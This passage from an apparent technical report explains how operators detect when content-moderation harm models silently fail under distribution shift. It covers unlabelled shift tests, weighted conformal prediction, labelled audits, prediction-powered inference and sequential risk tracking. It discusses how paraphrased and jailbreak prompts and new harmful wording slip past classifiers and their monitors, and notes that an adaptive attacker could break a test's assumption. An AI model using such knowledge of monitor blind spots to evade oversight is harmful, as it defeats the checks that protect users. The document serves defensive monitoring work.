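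MMD catches harmful shifts mainly by raising an alarm at almost every shift. CALD on TabICL has the best balance, but its lead over plain confidence is modest, and CALD on TabPFN has no lead. For this comparison, the researchers chose CALD's learning rates using known shifted data, which an operator would not have, but they report similar average performance with a fixed learning rate.

A monitor without labels cannot perfectly separate shifts that change accuracy from shifts that don't. The change in accuracy depends on how much traffic moves into the region where the model makes mistakes. The monitor cannot locate that region without labels, so it also responds to movement elsewhere.

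The 4.8-point cutoff also applies to overall accuracy, which falls by only 1.8 points in the recurring example's silent failure. The benchmark would therefore count that shift as harmless and give a monitor a better score for not raising an alarm.

### Looking for the silent failure

A flag rate uses one cutoff on the harm model's scores, while the KS statistic, D, uses every possible cutoff. D could therefore detect the new harmful messages if their scores were unusual, for example if many fell just below the flagging threshold. But these messages make up only 2% of traffic, so they can change D by at most 0.02. A single test at the 5% level needs more than 9,000 messages in each sample for a gap of 0.02 to be significant, so a window of 100 is far too small. If the new messages' scores are distributed like those of benign messages, D does not change.

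Embeddings may still reveal the new wording, but the signal is weak. When 2% of traffic changes, MMD² is only 0.02² = 0.0004 times the MMD² between the benign messages and the new ones. Random variation in MMD² shrinks in proportion to the sample size, so detecting the 2% change as clearly as a complete switch to the new messages would take about 2,500 times as many messages.

A classifier two-sample test is more useful here because it can focus on the new wording. A separator that recognised the new wording perfectly and assigned everything else to the reference would correctly label 2% of the window messages and all of the reference messages, for an overall accuracy of 51%. With 10,000 held-out messages from each side, that is nearly three standard errors above chance. The operator could also find the new wording by reading the messages that the separator scores as most typical of the new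 traffic. But if a football tournament took up another 5% of traffic, most of those messages would be about football.

Methods for detecting harmful shifts may not help. If every sampled version of the harm model classifies the new wording as benign, D3M finds no extra disagreement. An error predictor trained on old mistakes may also predict a low chance of error for the new messages.

If what counts as harmful changes but the messages stay the same, no test on unlabelled inputs can detect the change. Prinster and colleagues demonstrate this by changing the labels but not the inputs. Their betting test on labelled data raised an alarm, while the statistic for their input-only test stayed low. An input-only test can detect that an ambiguous new phrase has appeared, but not whether the phrase is harmful.

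A fixed reference eventually becomes outdated, so Leong recommends updating it in long deployments. But if harmful messages spread slowly enough, updating adds them to the reference, and the monitor comes to treat them as normal.

### Weighted conformal prediction after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator may want the harm model to keep running but to pass doubtful cases to people. Conformal prediction does this by replacing a single verdict with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For 90% coverage:

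1. Take labelled calibration messages and compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to each true label.
2. Find q, the value that 90% of these numbers do not exceed (with a small correction for sample size).
3. For each new message, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If the set contains both labels or neither, send the message to a reviewer.

The 90% coverage guarantee holds on average if new messages come from the same distribution as the calibration messages. Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration message in proportion to its density ratio, as importance weighting does.

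Suppose 10% of calibration messages use slang that the model misreads. The model gives the true labels of these messages probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 50%, and gives every other message's true label more than 50%. Then q is 0.5, and each message gets one label. If slang grows to half of all traffic, coverage falls to 50%. Weighting the calibration messages by the density ratio, which is 5 for slang and 0.56 for the rest, raises q to 0.9, because 90% of the total weight lies below that value. Every message with a probability of harm between 10% and 90% then gets both labels and goes to a reviewer, and coverage returns to 90%.

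The method depends on accurate density ratios. Leong estimated them with a linear separator on embeddings and kept the weights between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four harm models, the separator distinguished the calibration messages from the shifted ones perfectly. It gave every calibration message almost no chance of belonging to the new traffic, so every weight fell to 0.1. Equal weights are the same as no weights, apart from a small effect of how the new message itself counts. The results for paraphrased prompts were:

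| Harm model | Coverage before shift | After shift, unweighted | After shift, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The embeddings had 768 to 4,096 dimensions, but there were only 300 calibration messages. With more dimensions than examples, a linear separator can usually split even two random groups. Leong confirmed this on Text-Moderation by randomly splitting messages from a single source into two groups. The separator was 94% accurate on the messages used to train it but close to chance on other messages. An operator can run the same check before trusting the weights.

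Reducing the embeddings to the 32 dimensions along which they vary most let the weights differ. On real jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both models collapsed again. Leong did not test whether reducing the dimensions restores coverage for Text-Moderation or under other kinds of shift.

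Even these recoveries carry no guarantee, because the change was not a pure covariate shift. All the calibration messages were harmless, and all the shifted ones counted as harmful. Reweighting harmless messages does not show how the model scores harmful ones. Leong also did not measure how many messages would go to reviewers, and a system can reach 100% coverage by giving every message both labels.

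Prinster and colleagues run a betting test on the weighted results to check whether the weights work. When photographs were mildly brightened, the weights compensated for the shift and the test raised no alarm, but stronger brightening triggered one. The test requires the true labels of the new cases.

Even correct coverage would not limit how much harm a harm model misses. If 4% of messages were harmful, a system that labelled every message benign would reach 96% coverage while missing all the harmful ones.

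## Auditing with new labels

A fairly small number of trustworthy labels can reveal decoupling that unlabelled traffic does not show. Reviewers judge a random sample of recent messages and compare their judgements with the harm model's verdicts. This works under any kind of shift, because the labelled messages come from the target distribution.

### Sampling what the model passed

The sample must include messages that the model did not flag, because reviewing only flagged messages can measure false alarms but cannot find missed harm. Facebook (2021) acknowledges this limit in its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that the company found before users reported it. The rate had passed 97%, but it does not measure what the company misses. Facebook therefore puts more weight on prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Staff estimate prevalence by sampling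 content that people have seen and labeling what breaks the rules (Facebook, 2019). YouTube uses a similar method, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Counting views gives harmful content more weight the more often people see it.

In the recurring example of a silent failure, the harm model passes 93.3% of messages both before and after the new wording spreads. Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 300 passed messages in each period and raise an alarm if three or more in a sample are harmful.

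| | Source | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages among those passed | 200 (0.21%) | 2,100 (2.25%) |
| Expected number in 300 labels | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| Chance of three or more | 2.7% | 97% |

The flag rate is 6.7% in both columns, so it gives no warning, while 300 labels almost always do.

If harm were ten times rarer, reviewers would need ten times as many labels. For example, if the rate among passed messages rose from 0.021% to 0.225%, they would need 3,000 labels for the same two chances. At a minute per label, that is 50 hours of work instead of five. Smaller increases also take more labels to detect. Detecting a doubling from 0.21% to 0.43% with similar reliability takes about 9,500.

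If none of the 300 messages is harmful, the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate among passed messages is below about 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce such a sample only 5% of the time. They cannot conclude that the rate is still at its normal level of 0.21%. Even at that level, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful messages only 53% of the time, and a single harmful message raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. A service that must regularly show a rate below 1% would do better with 1,000 labels, which allow up to four harmful messages. The model in its normal state would pass that check 93% of the time.

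### Choosing which messages to label

Reviewers can get more from each label by sampling some messages more heavily than others. In stratified sampling, they divide the passed messages into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by the groups' sizes. Suppose a second classifier marks 10% of passed messages as suspicious, and these contain 80% of the missed harm. The reviewers label 150 suspicious messages and 150 others, and find 27 harmful messages in the first group and 1 in the second. Their estimate is

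0.1 × 27/150 + 0.9 × 1/150 = 2.4%.

This method has a standard error of 0.61 percentage points, compared with 0.86 for 300 purely random labels, so it is as precise as 600 random labels. But if the second classifier is no better than chance at finding the new harm, the standard error is 1.10 points, about the same as for 180 random labels.

Importance sampling gives each message its own chance of selection and divides its contribution to the estimate by that chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which uses its existing models' risk scores to choose content and a language model to label it. This weighting keeps the risk scores from biasing the estimate, provided every item has some chance of selection. If the sampler never picks messages with very low scores, the estimate will miss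 new harmful messages that score that low, and weighting can't correct the omission.

Active testing also updates each message's chance of selection as labels arrive. If the first harmful messages share an unfamiliar phrase, the sampler picks more messages with that phrase. Each message is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection at the time, so the estimate remains correct on average. If the sampler concentrates too heavily on where it predicts harm, it rarely picks other messages, and any harmful one it does pick from among them gets a very large weight. Using part of the labeling budget on messages chosen purely at random limits this problem.

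### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to save labels is to have an automated evaluator judge all the messages and use human labels to correct its average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the error identity to estimate a true average. They take the predicted average from a large unlabelled sample and add the average error measured on a small labelled one. The method generalises an old technique from survey sampling. A tuned version adds a factor λ:

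estimate = ȳ + λ × (f̄_all − f̄_labelled).

Here ȳ is the share of the labelled sample that people judge harmful, f̄_labelled is the share of the same sample that the evaluator marks as harmful, and f̄_all is the share of the unlabelled messages that it marks as harmful. The original method uses λ = 1, and setting λ = 0 ignores the evaluator. The estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even when the evaluator is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

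The harm model cannot act as the evaluator for passed messages, because its prediction for all of them is the same. Suppose the service instead uses a slower language model, which catches 80% of the missed harm and wrongly marks 1% of benign messages. It marks 2.78% of all passed messages. Reviewers label 300 at random and find 8 harmful ones (2.67%), while the evaluator marks 10 of the same 300 (3.33%). The sample evidently contains more suspicious messages than usual, so the method lowers the estimate. With λ = 0.64, the best value here, it is

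2.67% + 0.64 × (2.78% − 3.33%) ≈ 2.3%.

The true rate is 2.25%. Over many samples, the standard error falls from 0.86 to 0.60 points.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when unlabelled data are plentiful, the best λ reduces the number of labels required by the squared correlation between predictions and true labels. For yes-or-no verdicts, this share is

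p(s − m)² / [(1 − p) m(1 − m)],

where p is the harm rate, s is the evaluator's catch rate and m is the share of messages it marks. In the example it is 51%, so 300 labels do the work of about 610. Chen and colleagues also point out that no other asymptotically unbiased method can get more out of yes-or-no predictions.

If the evaluator also handles the new wording poorly and catches only 10% of the missed harm, it saves less than 2% of the labels. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is only about as precise as one from the human labels alone. Leaving λ at 1 can make the estimate less precise than that. Suppose the operator uses the harm model's own flags and 1,000 random labels to estimate the harm rate in all traffic after the shift. The standard error is 0.62 percentage points without the flags, 0.83 with λ = 1 and 0.58 with the best λ.

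Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an evaluator no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of labels needed. In their experiments on question answering and chat, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The evaluator in the example saves slightly more than half of the labels because it errs on only 1.4% of passed messages, while the harm model errs on 2.25%.

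Dorner and colleagues also warn against trusting an evaluator just because it usually agrees with people. An evaluator that agreed with reviewers on 98% of passed messages could report a harm rate of 0.25% when the true rate was 2.25%, if all its errors were misses. The reported rate would be close to the normal 0.21%, so using the evaluator without human labels would hide the failure again.

### Tracking risk as labels arrive

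An audit with a 2.7% false-alarm chance would raise about ten false alarms a year if the service ran it daily. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, control false alarms over the whole life of the model:

1. Choose a loss to track, such as 1 for a missed harmful message and 0 for anything else, and the largest acceptable increase, ε.
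2. Use labelled source data to compute an upper confidence bound, U, on the average loss before deployment.
3. After each new label, update a lower confidence bound, L, on the average loss since deployment. The bound must hold at all times at once, not just at one chosen time.
4. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U + ε.

If the average loss never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. This guarantee holds for any type of shift. The operator can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit.

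A betting test like the one described earlier can track missed harm. Suppose the limit is 1% of traffic, or 1.07% of passed messages. The bettor multiplies their money by 2.1 for each harmful message in the random sample and by 0.988 for each benign one. If the service stays within its limit, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. At the shifted rate of 2.25%, the money grows twentyfold after about 600 labels, or two days at 300 labels a day.

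This assumes that the bet starts when the shift does. If it starts earlier, the bettor steadily loses money until the shift and then has to win it back. An average over the model's whole life has the same weakness. If missed harm is 0.2% of traffic for 100 days and then jumps to 2.1%, the average takes another 73 days to reach 1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, which reacts faster but loses the lifetime guarantee, as with the repeated bets described earlier.

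One test of the basic method used a network trained on handwritten digits and defined harm as a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of the image changes tested, only shifting and distorting the digits' position was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. When fog was added to photographs, only the thickest level consistently triggered an alarm for lost coverage.

The loss must be bounded above, which matters for agents whose failures are rare but have very high costs. Suppose 99% of a robot's runs have a cost of 10 and 1% have a cost of 2,000. The average cost is 29.9, which is above a limit of 20. But an audit of 100 runs has a 37% chance of including no high-cost run, in which case the audited average would be 10.

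Most later methods are designed to shorten the detection delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay that shrinks as the shift becomes more harmful. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor error rates and coverage.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines risk tracking with an automated evaluator. At each step, the monitor received one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. When a language model began to receive questions it could not answer, its average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm around step 500, compared with around step 530 for tracking with labels alone. With a stronger evaluator, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 450. On increasingly noisy photographs, the combined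 method raised an alarm around step 760 and tracking with labels alone around step 800, while a monitor without labels never raised one. These gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a false-alarm chance of up to 25%, far more than most safety teams would accept.

### Weighted conformal martingales

The labelled betting test of Prinster and colleagues measures how unusual the model's error on each new case is compared with earlier errors. Its weighted version tolerates covariate shifts that the weights can correct. In data on medical spending, a mild shift made the unweighted test raise unnecessary alarms even though coverage had improved, while the weighted test raised no alarm.

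Prinster and colleagues then changed the relation between inputs and labels, and compared their test with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking method. The table gives the average number of labelled cases between the change and the alarm. The lifetime versions had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the restarting versions averaged at least 20,000 cases between false alarms.

| Data | Weighted test, lifetime | Risk tracking, lifetime | Weighted test, restarting | Risk tracking, restarting |
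|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The weighted test was three to five times faster under the lifetime guarantee, but most of that advantage disappeared with restarts. The two methods also differ in purpose, since the weighted test checks for any unexpected change in the errors, while risk tracking checks for an increase in the average loss. These tasks involved predicting quantities, where every label shows how large the error is. Harm labels are only yes or no, and nearly all the labels on passed messages are benign, so a harm model would probably need many more labels.

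Running an input-only test alongside the labelled one can suggest what caused an alarm. If both tests raise one, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct. If only the labelled test raises one, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift. That diagnosis could be wrong in the recurring example, because the new wording makes up only 2% of traffic and might not trigger the input-only test.

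Early versions of the paper omitted an assumption from the main theorem, and the corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations. The theorem now requires that each new case not depend on the order of the earlier ones. This assumption holds for the covariate shifts in the experiments, but an attacker who adapts each message to the last one blocked could violate it.

### Where labels come from

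Human review is the most direct source of labels. Reviewers should judge each message without seeing how the model classified it, since that could sway them. A slower evaluator with more context, such as a large language model that reads the whole conversation, costs less than human review. Shen and colleagues list typical weaknesses of such models as evaluators, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. Human labels on a random subset can correct the evaluator's errors on average, as in prediction-powered inference.

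Test cases with known labels take almost no effort to reuse, and they are most useful when the model or the software around it changes. If an update reduced the catch rate from 90% to 47.5%, testing on 100 known harmful messages would make the drop obvious. Sahoo and colleagues recommend checking a harm model on labelled data whenever the language model behind it is updated, and say that few production systems do so. But old test cases cannot represent new kinds of harm. In the recurring example, the model would still catch 90% of harmful messages in the old wording, so the test would show no problem.

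Real outcomes, such as injuries, collisions or complaints, are closest to the true cost, but they reveal some kinds of violation more often than others. The victim of a scam may complain weeks later, while neither party to a drug sale is likely to complain at all, so a service that used only complaints as labels would miss the drug sales. Preventive action also hides outcomes, since nobody can observe what a withheld message would have led to, or whether a patient treated early would otherwise have developed sepsis.

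### Delayed, biased and drifting labels

Leong notes that labels for safety systems rarely arrive in real time, so a periodic review may reveal a failure only after days or weeks. At 10,000 messages a day, the harm model in the recurring example lets through 210 harmful ones daily, or nearly 1,500 in a week.

Delay also biases the estimate if harmful cases take longer to label. Suppose reviewers finish 290 of 300 messages on the first day and find them all benign, while the other 10, which include 7 harmful ones, go to a specialist. An estimate based on the finished labels is zero. The operator can wait until all 300 are labeled, or count every pending message as harmful, which gives an upper bound of 3.3% for the sample.

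Small reviewer errors matter a great deal when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of benign messages harmful, the audit with 300 labels raises a false alarm about 70% of the time instead of 2.7%. A second, independent review of every message marked harmful removes most of these errors and takes little work, because there are few such messages. It doesn't catch harmful messages that reviewers marked benign. If reviewers recognise only 30% of the harmful messages in the new wording, the audit's chance of detecting the shift falls from 97% to 45%. To measure how often reviewers miss harm, the operator can mix known harmful messages into the queue and have experts recheck a random sample of the messages that reviewers called benign. The expert recheck matters more for new wording, because the operator can't plant examples of harm that nobody has recognised yet.

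Labels drift when the standard behind them changes. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 slightly raised the measured share of views on violating videos. Such a rise can happen even if users aren't posting worse material. An operator can check for drift by slipping the same old messages into the review queue in every period. If reviewers start to judge them differently, the standard or its application has changed. Relabelling an earlier random sample under the new rules then separates the effect of the rules from that of new traffic.

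Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology* points out that even accurate labels leave sampling error, so an unbiased estimate can differ from the true rate by chance. An operator who compares an audit with a safety limit should therefore use the upper end of the confidence interval. If 10 of 1,000 messages sampled at random from all passed traffic are labeled harmful, the estimated rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.7%.
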